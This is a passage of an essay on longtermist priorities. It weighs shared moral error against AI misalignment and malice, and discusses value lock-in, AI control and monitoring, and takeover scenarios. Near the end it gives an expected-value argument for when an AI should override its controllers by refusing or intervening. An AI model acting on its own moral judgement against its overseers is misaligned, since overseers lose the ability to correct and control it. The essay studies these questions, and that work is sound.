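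None of this work shows what much more capable systems would do. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 got nearly all their moral ideas from people. A superintelligent system might find its own evidence and arguments, which could weaken the loop, but it might also be much more persuasive, which would strengthen it. The tests on animals cannot settle the matter either because they, like the tests of AI judges, could not reveal an error that their authors share.

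Some researchers want to train AI to expect moral change instead of copying the values of the day. *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) began this work before the WildChat study. The team collected English-language books, laws and other texts from 1221 to 2022 and trained two versions of Meta's Llama 3 on the texts from each of nine centuries, to stand in for people of the time. The resulting 18 models can be used to test whether an AI system can keep up with changing values, predict the next change, or influence the simulated people without holding back the changes that history records.

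Projecting past trends in values forward brought little benefit over tracking current values. When the task was to anticipate future values, the best tracking method scored 31.7 and the best projection method scored 31.3. When the AI and the simulated people influenced each other, projection led by 39.0 to 38.6. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory and acknowledge that their models reflect the real history of values only to a limited extent.

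A deeper problem with the scoring is that the researchers treat later values as the standard of progress to avoid imposing their own morality. An AI system in 1900 that correctly predicted how people in 2000 would regard chickens would therefore score well, even though the change included the rise of factory farming.

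## Whether an error must be permanent to be the greatest danger

Extinction is permanent because it leaves nobody to put anything right. A society that abandons a moral error after a century has done terrible harm, but the harm stops. This is an objection to ranking shared moral error above extinction, since a moral error can be as permanent as extinction only if something stops every later generation from correcting it.

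### How long an error lasts

Suppose that an error does an amount of harm *h* every year, and that society has a chance *r* of correcting it in any year. The error is certain to do its harm in the first year. The chance that it survives into the second year is 1 − *r*, into the third (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected total harm is:

*h* + *h*(1 − *r*) + *h*(1 − *r*)² + … = *h*/*r*

If *r* is 1%, society can expect about 100 years' worth of harm. If *r* is 0.01%, it can expect about 10,000 years' worth.

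The error can be worse than a one-off catastrophe of fixed size, such as a pandemic from which humanity recovers. If the pandemic would do as much harm as the error does in 1,000 years, the error is worse whenever *r* is below 0.1%.

Nobody knows what *r* is, and low values can account for most of the expected harm even if they are unlikely. Suppose someone is 90% sure that *r* is 1% and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is only 0.01%. The expected harm is then 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,090 years' worth, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the less likely case. So someone can be confident that an error will end within a few generations and still have good reason to worry mostly about the chance that it won't.

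The loss from extinction depends on how long civilisation would otherwise have lasted. (This sets aside MacAskill's point that another species or aliens might take humanity's place.) Let *v* be the value of a year of civilisation without the error, *q* the yearly chance that civilisation would end anyway, *h* the harm the error does each year, and *r* the yearly chance that society corrects it. Extinction now would lose about *v*/*q*. The error would last until society corrected it or civilisation ended, so its total harm would be about *h*/(*r* + *q*). If *q* is 0.01% and *r* is 1%, extinction loses 10,000 years' worth of value and the error does 99 years' worth of harm. For the two to be equally bad, the error's yearly harm would have to be 101 times the value of a year of civilisation. If *r* were zero, the yearly harm would only have to equal that value.

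These sums assume that the harm is the same every year. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney considers a civilisation that spreads through space, so that its potential value grows with the cube of time. If the harm from an error grew the same way, the expected total would be proportional to 1/*r*⁴, and cutting *r* to a tenth would multiply that total by 10,000 instead of 10.

### How AI could stop correction

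Many rulers have wanted their values to last. The pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of every Egyptian god but one, and gave his monuments names like "Sturdy are the Monuments of the Sun Disc Forever". The old religion gradually returned after he died. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) lists four things that have brought down past regimes: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technologies that favour new values, and rebellion. It argues that AGI could help a regime overcome all four.

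They use "lock-in" to mean a large fall in uncertainty about how some important feature of the future will turn out in the long run. Extinction is one example. Their main claim is that an institution could use AGI to faithfully pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, perhaps trillions, if most of the world's military and economic powers agreed to set it up and let it defend itself. They don't claim that anyone will do this.

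Forethought's plan for an AGI that enforces a constitution would protect the regime from rebellion, because it would not need human soldiers or officials. The regime could also afford to watch anyone who might attack it. According to Finnveden and colleagues, renting roughly as much computing power as a human brain uses cost about $10 an hour in 2022, and they expected the price to fall. Forethought adds that two rival powers could use AI to enforce a permanent treaty, so neither would need to rule the other.

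AI could also preserve values in much more detail than writing can. People can read the Bible, but they cannot ask its writers about a technology invented last year. A stored AGI, or a digital copy of a human mind, could answer such questions. Damage to a digital record can also be corrected by comparing several copies. If five copies each have an independent 1% chance of an error at some point in the record, the majority will be wrong there only about 0.001% of the time.

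The harder problem is value drift, a gradual change in an AI system's goals as it learns about the world. Finnveden and colleagues suggest restarting an unaltered copy of the original system for each important decision, or having several copies vote. If a philosophical argument kept changing the copies' minds, the institution could stop showing it to them. All these safeguards would counter any departure from the founders' values. If the founders believed that digital minds were mere tools, the safeguards would restore that belief whenever an AI system began to doubt it.

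Very long-lived rulers are a more familiar fear. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Without copies or loyal machines, though, a longer life might not extend a dictator's rule by much. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power only about four years longer, presumably because most would still lose power in some other way.

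A society can also stop changing without a dictator. According to a remark often credited to the physicist Max Planck, science advances one funeral at a time, as younger people with better views replace their elders. MacAskill suggests that moral progress may work the same way. Once people can choose the values of the AI systems they create, and perhaps of their own children, they may pass on the morality of the day almost perfectly. They might also make their own beliefs permanent. A religious believer could make his faith immune to evidence, and social pressure could lead ordinary people to give themselves an unshakeable horror of whatever views their community condemns. This route to lock-in fits shared moral error best, since nobody has to seize power or even want to prevent moral progress.

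Early settlement of space could make the first distribution of resources permanent. MacAskill says that a few minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output might be enough to send small probes throughout the Milky Way and to other galaxies. He thinks star systems would probably be easier to defend than to conquer, because an attacker would have to cross light-years in view of the defenders. Whoever claimed or bought the stars first could then keep them. Ideas could still spread between systems, as he points out, but no outsider could force an owner to act on them.

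### Lock-in escape velocity

A regime does not need all this technology at the start. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill describes a world government that can at first hold power for only ten years, but uses those years to secure another twenty, and those twenty to secure another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", by analogy with the idea that people could live indefinitely if medicine extended their lives faster than they aged.

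The earlier model's *r* is no longer constant. Suppose a regime has a 10% chance of falling in its first ten years, a 5% chance in the next twenty, and a 2.5% chance in the forty after that, with the risk halving each time the period doubles. The chance that it never falls is then about 81%. If the risk were instead 10% in every period, however long the period, the regime would certainly fall eventually. But it would still have a 35% chance of surviving the first ten periods, which together last more than 10,000 years.

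The same process could protect a value that nobody thinks of as a regime. MacAskill's example is the liberal values in the American constitution, which have lasted about 250 years. If the United States led the way to superintelligence and built those values into AI-enforced institutions, its founders might end up shaping the very distant future.

MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes spread around their average. If there were only two possible futures, one good and one bad, each with a 50% chance, a fall of a third would be like learning that one of them had a 79% chance. He thinks most of the fall will come from causes other than extinction or AI takeover.

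This is a personal estimate, and it covers more than shared moral error, since a dictator or an early scramble for space would also reduce the variance. On this estimate, two-thirds of the variance remains, so someone who accepts it can believe both that this century matters enormously and that people after 2100 will still have a great deal to decide.

### Reasons to expect errors to end

Some supporters of the idea of lock-in have doubts about it. Holden Karnofsky argued that this could be the most important century in history, but in *Weak point in “most important century”* (Cold Takes, 2021) he named lock-in as a weak point of his case and called his main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". A year later, Finnveden and colleagues gave a much fuller argument in *AGI and Lock-in*, but they admit that they cannot rule out every source of drift.

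The economist Robin Hanson thinks that things that do not die normally drift. In Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he observes that firms, cities and nations have no fixed lifespan, yet their values often change a great deal. Computer software is immortal too, and it "consistently rots" as the world around it changes. But no firm or city has been able to bring back its founders to check its latest decision. Hanson's examples show that immortality does not keep values stable, but they do not show that nothing could.

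Finnveden and colleagues accept that if there are moral truths that careful thinkers tend to find, institutions with very different starting values might come to behave alike, as long as they were willing to do ambitious philosophy. An institution could then prevent its values from drifting only by refusing to think about some questions. On this view, a society would have to stop looking for its mistakes to lock in a moral error. A society confident in its values might do this without noticing that it had lost anything.

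In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, the philosopher Eric Schliesser (2022) argues that the political conditions for lock-in are far-fetched. The claim that lock-in could last millions of years begins with most of the great powers agreeing to create one institution, which he calls utopian to expect while climate change puts them under growing stress. He also denies that technology naturally makes values more uniform, noting that writing led to an explosion of new ideas. MacAskill compares the present to China's Hundred Schools of Thought, an age of competing philosophies. Schliesser replies that historians also call that age the Warring States period, and that the absence of an empire helped many philosophies to flourish.

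This is a fair objection to the most extreme scenario, but Finnveden and colleagues describe a single dominant institution only to show that stability is feasible in at least one case. They think values might become stable with much less effort. Separate countries could each design obedient successors, and separate star systems could each be impossible to conquer. But if they held different values, some would probably avoid any given error. An uncorrectable error shared by all of civilisation still seems to require either one dominant power or a moral consensus that was already worldwide.

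Because a shared error needs a dominant power to make it permanent, it is hard to say which danger is to blame. Schliesser notes that most of MacAskill's historical examples of long-lasting values resulted from conquest. If a shared error became permanent only because a dictator took over, stopping the dictator would have kept it from becoming permanent, so blaming the whole loss on shared error would be misleading. An AI takeover would also lock in values, but they would be the AI's. MacAskill answers that power could become concentrated without a coup. If AI speeds up its own development, even a small lead could make one country or alliance far stronger than all the others, and its citizens might sincerely support the values it went on to protect.

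Rivals might also be aliens. Hanson expects a civilisation that began on Earth to meet competing aliens in about a billion years, so he rejects the word "forever". This is a good objection to the word, but an error that lasted a billion years would be hardly less bad for its victims than a permanent one.

Another doubt is that nobody today can predictably affect the distant future, because the effects of what people do will "wash out". Tarsney explains that an improvement has lasting value only if it would persist and would not have happened later anyway. If an error does harm *h* each year, and a society has a yearly chance *r* of correcting it and *s* of falling into it again, the expected benefit of starting without the error is about *h*/(*r* + *s*). If both chances are 1%, correcting the error today prevents only about 50 years' worth of harm, because the society might soon have corrected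 it anyway or might soon relapse.

Outside events can have the same effect. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Tarsney's argument, later events can cancel the long-term benefits of an action. Tarsney calls these exogenous nullifying events. He concludes that people who maximise expected value, and will act on tiny chances of astronomical benefits, have a robust case for working on the far future. On some plausible views of the world, though, he finds that the case depends heavily on those tiny chances.

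Wash-out is mainly an objection to claims about what people can achieve. An error could last a million years even if nobody alive today could have known how to prevent it. That would be a reason for researchers to work on something else, but it would not make the error less harmful.

### Harm without permanence

An error can do enormous damage even if *r* is well above zero. If people keep slaughtering 70 billion farmed animals a year and *r* is 1%, they will kill an expected 7 trillion more before they correct the error. A catastrophe that killed everyone alive would kill about 8 billion people, or one person for every 875 of those animals. Someone who thinks that the life and death of a farmed animal are more than 1/875 as bad as a human death should consider this temporary error worse than those 8 billion deaths. Extinction would then be worse overall only because of what else is lost,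 which for most people who rank it first is the future.

A reform that takes a few decades might seem rapid to human historians, but digital minds could experience it as a very long time. Finnveden and colleagues quote Hanson's suggestion that a typical human mind running on a computer might experience a thousand years for every year that passes outside. If a campaign for digital minds took 46 years, as the British campaign against slavery did, minds running at that speed would have experienced 46,000 years of mistreatment by the time it won.

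An error can also end but leave permanent consequences. Suppose governments will divide up the stars in 20 years, and people have a 1% chance each year of recognising that digital minds matter. The chance that people will still be mistaken when the stars are divided is about 82% (0.99²⁰). If they realise 50 years later that they were wrong to leave digital minds with nothing, the owners of distant star systems will not have to give anything back. In such a case the mistaken belief need only last until the decision, so even a fairly high *r* gives little protection.

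Whether an error must be permanent to be the greatest danger depends on how people measure the harm. A temporary error could easily cause the most suffering. But it is much less likely to be as bad as extinction if the harm includes losing everything good that humanity might have done over billions of years, unless people make irreversible choices while the error prevails.

### The opposite mistake

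People who fear lock-in could also err by leaving good values unprotected. The expiring laws that Williams recommends could include a ban on enslaving digital minds. If the ban came up for renewal every ten years and had a 2% chance of failing each time, it would have about an 18% chance of lapsing within a century.

Making everything easy to change is not enough to reduce the share of time a society spends in error. If a society keeps moving in and out of an error, with a yearly chance *r* of correction and *s* of relapse, it spends a fraction *s*/(*r* + *s*) of its time in error over a long period. If both chances are 1%, that is half the time. Making both ten times as likely shortens each spell of error, and making both ten times less likely makes each spell ten times as long, but the fraction stays at half. It falls only if correction becomes more likely relative to relapse.

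Good values can disappear without anyone arguing against them. Bentham's Bulldog worries that rivals in space may have to spend their resources on conflict or rapid expansion to keep up. Settlers who stopped to build good lives would fall behind those who did not, until little of value remained. Forethought points out that refusing to entrench one's values can seem "morally reckless" because it leaves open the chance that fascists will one day take over.

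Finnveden and colleagues think some stability may be necessary to keep bad values from becoming permanent. They suggest institutions that can change only through processes their members endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. This would protect the means of correcting errors without protecting any particular conclusion. MacAskill calls the problem the "lock-in paradox", because people must lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in.

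MacAskill wants to preserve a plurality of values, and he suggests rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous. Hanson thinks this could cause the loss of plurality it is meant to prevent, because a body strong enough to impose such rules on powerful nations could also impose its own values. He expects values to converge much faster under central control than through competition. He suspects that many people favour such control because they believe they already know the best values and fear that those values would lose a fair contest.

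A commitment to open-mindedness also favours some moral views over others. MacAskill hopes that if any values are to guide the future permanently, they will be "open-minded, ecumenical, and morally exploratory". Schliesser (2023), in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, replies that real pluralism also means tolerating people who are closed-minded and dislike moral risk, and that nobody has authorised a movement to legislate for humanity. Anyone who guaranteed moral exploration would have to decide, for example, whether a religious community could design its children never to doubt their faith. Allowing this might make the community's errors permanent, while forbidding it would enforce a moral view that might itself be wrong.

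## What each view implies for research priorities

Someone who is sure that shared moral error is the largest danger might still do more good by working on another one. A very large problem may hardly respond to extra work, or so many people may already be working on it that one more makes little difference. Forethought therefore judges a problem by three things, which multiply together to give the value of adding one researcher:

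scale × tractability × neglectedness

Scale is the value of solving 1% of the problem. Tractability is the percentage of the problem that 1% more work would solve, and neglectedness is the percentage by which one more researcher would increase the work.

### When the largest danger should not come first

Suppose the expected loss is 60 points of the future's value from shared moral error, 30 from misalignment and 10 from malice, and that 100 people work on shared error, 2,000 on misalignment and 1,000 on malice. These invented numbers show how the order of priorities can change. One more researcher would increase the work on shared error by 1%, on misalignment by 0.05% and on malice by 0.1%. If 1% more work solves 0.1% of any of the problems, one more researcher on shared error prevents a loss of 0.06 points (0.6 × 0.1 × 1). The table gives this figure as 60 thousandths of a point and then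 varies tractability.

| Assumption about tractability | Shared error | Misalignment | Malice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same for all three | 60 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Shared error 10 times less tractable | 6 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Shared error 100 times less tractable | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Shared error 100 times less tractable, malice twice as tractable | 0.6 | 1.5 | 2 |

Shared error is the largest danger in every row, but the next researcher should not work on it if it is more than 40 times less tractable than misalignment. In the last row, that researcher should work on malice, even though it is the smallest danger.

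The ranking also changes as people move between problems. If 900 more people joined the work on shared error, a further recruit would increase it by only 0.1%. The 6 in the second row would fall to about 0.6, and misalignment would rank first. A problem that is the best choice for one researcher may therefore be a poor choice for a thousand. For this reason, Forethought recommends a mixture of work, and it expects that a person's skills will often decide which problem they should choose.

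### Estimates of neglectedness and tractability

Forethought guesses that work on Flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than work on Surviving, in money and skilled labour. The guess rests partly on the fact that most people already want to stay alive, not on a count of salaries or grants. The American government values preventing one death at about $10 million, based on what people will pay to reduce their own risks. On that basis, cutting the risk of a catastrophe that would kill everyone in the country by 0.1 percentage points is worth over $1 trillion to Americans. Governments spend far less than that, but people would want them to spend more if they came to believe in the danger. Hardly anyone wants as strongly for distant galaxies to be put to their best use.

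Flourishing covers much more than shared error, and some parts of it attract plenty of attention. Many people work against autocracy, for instance, though very few work on AI-enabled coups. The treatment of farmed animals is one candidate for a shared error, and a comment collected by Tremlett (2025) in *Discussion Thread* cites an estimate that the world spends less than $200 million a year on advocacy for these animals. More than 70 billion are slaughtered each year, so that is less than a third of a cent per animal.

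MacAskill doesn't put Flourishing above Surviving because work on Flourishing is less tractable, which he concedes is the best argument against his view. Forethought guesses that it is 10 to 100 times less tractable, which roughly cancels its advantage in neglectedness, but also thinks the scale of the problem is about 100 times greater. If Flourishing is only 10 times more neglected and is 100 times less tractable, it still comes out 10 times ahead (100 × 10 ÷ 100). With MacAskill's illustrative ratio of 36 in place of 100 for scale, it would be 3.6 times ahead. His claim that the two are "in the same ballpark" is therefore more cautious than his numbers, which suggests that he doesn't fully trust them.

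If work on Flourishing has a scale advantage of 100 and a neglectedness advantage of 10, it would lose its priority only if it were over 1,000 times less tractable. Forethought doubts that tractability varies that much. Suppose each doubling of the work on a typical problem solves a tenth of it. If a problem were ten times less tractable, each doubling would solve 1%, so solving a tenth would take ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the present work. If it were ten times more tractable, one doubling would solve all of it, and few large, neglected problems can be that easy. Forethought concludes that problems on which people can make any progress usually differ in tractability by at most a factor of about 100.

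That argument does not apply to problems where people can make no progress or where their efforts backfire. If nobody knows how to make a society less likely to share a moral error, the scale of the problem is no reason to assign anyone to it. A campaign could also backfire by winning expensive rights for machines that feel nothing.

Forethought gives several reasons to expect slow progress. A foundation can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic, or pay for alignment research, without persuading anyone else, but rights for digital minds would need legislation and perhaps treaties, and the minds' owners would have a financial reason to resist. Other questions, such as who should own distant stars, may not become urgent until AI can do most of the thinking about them, which could make early work irrelevant. New fields also take years to build. Forethought says this work looks comparatively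 better if AGI is at least three years away.

In their analysis for Forethought, MacAskill and Philip Trammell are optimistic mainly because of the history of AI safety. They were once very sceptical that anyone could make progress on AI takeover, because there were almost no organisations to join or fund, but now there are dozens. However, a field can grow without making the world safer, and after the break-ins of 2026 it is hard to say how much of the risk those organisations have removed. MacAskill and Trammell also chose this example knowing that the field had grown, and causes that never made progress would have been less likely to come to mind.

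### A debate among effective altruists

In March 2025 the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for discussing how to do the most good, held a week-long debate on the same choice. Users voted on whether reducing the chance of "our" extinction is better, at the margin, than increasing the value of futures in which "we" survive. "At the margin" referred to the best use of the next talented person or funder, assuming they had no preference between the two.

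The voters chose to take part, and many already accepted that the distant future matters enormously. They were not a sample of AI researchers, let alone the public. An average of their votes would also be hard to interpret, because they read the question differently, and two people who wanted the same research could vote on opposite sides. The organisers defined "we" as all intelligent life that began on Earth, including AI, so an AI takeover that killed every human might not count as extinction. William Kiely ignored this definition and agreed fairly strongly with the statement. Owen Cotton-Barratt applied it and treated work against AI takeover almost entirely as a way to improve the future, so he voted the other way.

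At least half a dozen of the voters' comments that Tremlett collected cite how hard it is to improve the future. A user called Buck thought that improving good futures was probably more important but "much less tractable". Nick Laing called the hope of steering politics or AI welfare 50 to 100 years ahead a pipe dream, and asked for examples of such work from 20 years ago that still matters. A contributor to *Existential Choices Debate Week* noticed that the question of what people can do to make the future better kept coming up.

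Voters also disagreed about neglectedness. Derek Shiller argued that everyone has reason to fear extinction, while few people think about how to reach a worthwhile future. Another user replied that nearly every political movement is trying to improve the future. Shiller answered that those movements mostly assume the world will keep working as it has for the past 50 years, and that far fewer people are planning for a world in which AGI is common. Both points seem right. Socialists, libertarians and environmentalists all try to correct what they see as society's moral errors, but very little of that work concerns digital minds.

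Some voters feared that such work would do harm. Tremlett, who organised the thread, was uncomfortable with shaping the future beyond making sure it exists, because visions he would have found unobjectionable a century ago would probably seem bad to him now. Ozzie Gooen worried about competition between moral views, in which utilitarians capturing 5% more of the universe for their own aims would leave everyone else with 5% less. Both objections apply much more strongly to promoting a particular moral view than to helping a society notice its mistakes.

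### Work on shared moral error

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) gives the most detailed list of projects. MacAskill, who wrote it, warns that many of his suggestions may turn out to be misguided or even harmful.

He would like developers to build AI that wants to do whatever turns out to be good and is unsure what that is. An AI with a slightly mistaken way of reasoning about ethics might correct itself, whereas one with slightly mistaken values would be more likely to protect them. He doubts that companies will build such systems, because they want models whose moral judgements are predictable and uncontroversial.

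Bentham's Bulldog thinks improving an AI's character is no harder in principle than alignment, but in practice character may be harder to test. A developer can check whether a model deleted the file it was told to delete, but people don't agree on the answers needed to check its views on population ethics. Developers could still test whether it identifies contradictions, gives the strongest case for views it rejects, and changes its views for good reasons.

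AI could also help people examine their own values. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) count value lock-in among the hazards of advanced AI, including cases where groups get stuck in a bad situation that is hard to escape. They propose "value clarification", which would use AI for research in moral philosophy. MacAskill suggests that donors could pay for the computing power to have advanced models do such research as soon as they are good enough. Someone would first have to produce high-quality data for judging conceptual arguments, and those people might share the moral error.

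A second line of work is about which AI systems matter morally. MacAskill wants more companies to follow Anthropic in hiring staff to work on AI welfare, and wants governments to put even vague principles about digital welfare into their policies. Most discussion so far has been about consciousness and suffering, but he thinks people also need to discuss early on whether AI systems should own property, earn wages or vote. Nobody has good answers yet, but companies may settle some of these questions by habit, because once they are used to owning digital workers, they will not want to give them up.

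Temporary commitments would limit the damage from wrong answers because, like Williams's expiring laws, they would lapse unless renewed. Thomas Jefferson thought that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years, since the earth belongs to the living. A more recent example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. MacAskill adds that a law could expire after a set amount of computation instead of a number of years, since 20 years could be a very long time for fast-running digital minds.

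Better collective decisions could help on many issues at once. Most democracies ask voters to name one candidate, which reveals very little about what they want. Under approval voting, they can mark every candidate they find acceptable. A deliberative assembly goes further by giving randomly chosen citizens time to study and debate a question. MacAskill says no major institution has made much use of decades of research on such methods, largely because a new voting system changes who holds power. He suggests using AI to inform voters and to simulate new institutions before anyone creates them. If voters share a mistake, a better voting system would not correct it, but deliberation might if someone argued against it.

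### Work on misalignment and malice

Research on misalignment tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and to let people correct them if they don't. Developers can also aim for what MacAskill calls control, meaning that the AI could not do serious harm even if it tried. For example, a company might have other AI systems monitor everything the model does and report anything suspicious to staff, who could shut it down. Developers could also make a takeover less attractive to AI systems by training them to care little about distant rewards or by paying them for their work.

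Hendrycks and Mazeika divide safety research into four areas: withstanding attacks and unusual events, detecting hazards, making the AI itself less hazardous, and improving the institutions around it. They also warn that research meant to improve safety can backfire by making AI more capable, and they judge a project by whether it improves the balance between safety and capability.

Hendrycks and Mazeika measure progress in "nines of reliability". If a system avoids failure with probability *p*, its number of nines is −log₁₀(1 − *p*), so 90% reliability is one nine and 99% is two. Each extra nine cuts the chance of failure to a tenth. Whether extra nines bring diminishing returns depends on whether the danger recurs. For a single event, going from 90% to 99% prevents nine failures in a hundred cases, while going from 99% to 99.9% prevents less than one more. If the same risk returns every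 year, the expected time until failure rises from 10 years to 100 and then to 1,000. Hendrycks and Mazeika have recurring risks in mind when they say that extra nines do not suffer steeply diminishing returns. On MIRI's view that humanity gets only one attempt at superintelligence, the later nines are worth much less, though most of MIRI's researchers would say that nobody has reached even 90% reliability yet.

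Work against malice includes safeguards on dangerous biological and cyber knowledge, and security against model theft. It also includes physical defences, such as equipment that sterilises indoor air with ultraviolet light, which work whatever an attacker has learned and don't require anyone to spot the one dangerous person among thousands.

To prevent coups, MacAskill recommends that developers train AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help anyone seize power, then test the systems for secret loyalties. He also recommends that companies limit their senior executives' access to these systems. Armies should, in his view, buy AI from several suppliers, so that systems with the same hidden loyalty cannot control every weapon, and more than one branch of government should oversee its use. These measures would slow legitimate decisions too, and their supporters may find the delay hard to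 defend in a military crisis.

Some projects address both misalignment and malice. Hendrycks and Mazeika give the example of anomaly detection, which flags unusual behaviour by a system or its users. It might catch an AI gaming its objective or a person using an AI for weapons research. It would be much less likely to catch a shared moral error, because conduct that everyone accepts does not look unusual.

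### Obedience or independent moral judgement

The programmes conflict most sharply over what an AI should do when it thinks its controllers are morally wrong. An AI that always obeys will carry out their errors, but one that acts on its own judgement may itself be wrong, and people may be unable to stop it.

Let *a* be the chance that the AI is right when it disagrees. Acting on its own judgement produces a benefit *B* if it is right and a harm *H* if it is wrong. It should act only if *a* × *B* is greater than (1 − *a*) × *H*, or equivalently, if *a* is greater than *H*/(*B* + *H*). If the benefit and the harm are equal, the AI must be right more than half the time. If a wrong action is irreversible and does ten times as much harm as a right one would do good, the AI must be right more than about 91% of the time.

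Refusing to take part usually does less harm than seizing a data centre. If a mistaken refusal does half as much harm as a justified one does good, refusing does more good than harm on average as long as the AI is right more than a third of the time. This is a strong reason to let AI refuse and argue before letting it intervene. However, a refusal also achieves less, since a company can often find another model to do the work.

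*a* is hard to measure for errors that a whole society shares, because its members will judge the AI wrong exactly when it has detected their error. More independence also does not protect against an error the AI learned in training.

MacAskill sees "real and major trade-offs" between giving AI good values and making it corrigible. He still wants more work on values, partly because AI will give advice. He contrasts a president whose advisers have moral character with one surrounded by yes-men. Good values would also be insurance in case AI took over despite every precaution. A system that cared somewhat about people might leave them a flourishing society on Earth, and might do something worthwhile with the rest of the universe.

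Anthropic and OpenAI have settled the conflict differently in the documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic's 2026 constitution ranks human oversight above ethics for now, but otherwise leaves Claude considerable room for moral judgement. Anthropic wants Claude to treat moral questions as open and approach them with humility. It also wants Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, as a soldier or an official might refuse.

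The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec rely more on a chain of command. OpenAI's rules come first, then instructions from developers who build products with the model, then instructions from users. The model may raise concerns, but it may not adopt goals of its own, and OpenAI specifically bars it from acting as an enforcer of morality.

If a company asked each model to manage its miserable digital workers, and no law or company rule forbade it, Claude could decline because it thought the work was wrong. A model following OpenAI's document would have less room to decline, though it could point out that the workers might be suffering. Neither model could sabotage the data centre or secretly free the workers.

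Anthropic's approach protects somewhat better against shared moral error but makes behaviour less predictable. OpenAI's approach makes it clearer who is responsible, because the reasons for a refusal should be in rules that anyone can read and criticise. Either company could still train away a model's correct objection. It could reduce that risk by recording what its models refuse to do and letting outsiders study the record before the next version replaces those models.

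### Who should control AI, and who should use it

The programmes also differ on how widely to spread power. One project with a large lead could pause for safety tests without losing its lead, whereas ten rivals might each fear that the others would carry on if it paused. But MacAskill warns that whoever runs the only superintelligence could gradually become something like a world government. The project's board would choose the system's values and how to interpret them, so one group's moral mistakes could affect everyone.

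He prefers a project run by several countries, or by one country with power spread widely inside it. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan already control essential parts of the supply chain for advanced chips, which gives them bargaining power. Spreading power this way should make a coup harder, but it protects less against shared error if all the partners hold the same moral views. More partners also mean more places from which someone could steal a model.

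People who fear malice want to restrict access to the most capable models, while people who fear shared error want citizens and officials to have good AI advisers. MacAskill thinks society is more likely to rely on AI advice too little than too much, and he expects governments to lag behind because of procurement rules, privacy concerns and distrust. The two aims are often compatible, since a company can block instructions for making a virus and still let everyone ask whether factory farming is wrong. They conflict when an ability that improves advice can also be used for harm. For example, a model that can explain moral arguments persuasively can also write propaganda.

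Giving AI systems rights could raise or lower the danger of misalignment. A system that owns property and can seek payment for its work has less to gain from a takeover. Having to pay AI workers would also slow AI development. But giving AI too many rights too early could make people more likely to lose control of it. Research on moral status is useful even to people who care only about human safety, because they need to know which concessions would be wise.

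### Where the programmes agree

All three programmes would benefit from slower development, especially during an intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement. Like MIRI's proposed delay, slower development would leave more time for safety research and moral argument, and for governments to prepare for new weapons. OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses in 2026 show that companies can stop some work for weeks, but competition makes a long pause much harder.

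If either the United States or China slows down, the other might race ahead. MacAskill thinks cooperation is easier than this suggests, because each country would probably find out if the other broke an agreement and could respond. Leaders who are already powerful also have little reason to welcome an economy that doubles every six months. One country could start by limiting how many power stations it builds each year, which others can see, and inviting its rival to do the same. Limits on software would be much harder to check.

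A country might also slow down if it already had a long lead, or if its rivals let it go first in return for a share of the benefits. MacAskill argues that getting 80% of an enormous gain for certain is much better than an 80% chance of getting all of it. But both routes leave one country or coalition ahead, so people worried about malice would accept them only with strong limits on its power.

All three programmes also aim to keep decisions reversible. People who fear misalignment want to be able to switch off a system, those who fear malice want to be able to remove a ruler, and those who fear shared error want to be able to repeal a law. Some of these protections are easy to add now. MacAskill suggests that new space laws could make travel beyond the solar system, or claims to resources there, conditional on international agreement. Few people would object today, because few expect such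 journeys soon. Companies with ships ready to leave would have more reason to object, because the same clause could deny them the resources of a galaxy.

Preventing disasters that most of humanity would survive is another shared interest. A pandemic or war that killed billions could destroy existing democracies, and MacAskill expects that the survivors would be less trusting, less cooperative and less open to new moral ideas. He also suspects that if history ran again, the world would usually be less democratic than it is today, so the lost democracies might not come back. A biologist whose only aim is to stop terrorists from starting a pandemic may therefore also be protecting the kind of society that can notice its moral errors.
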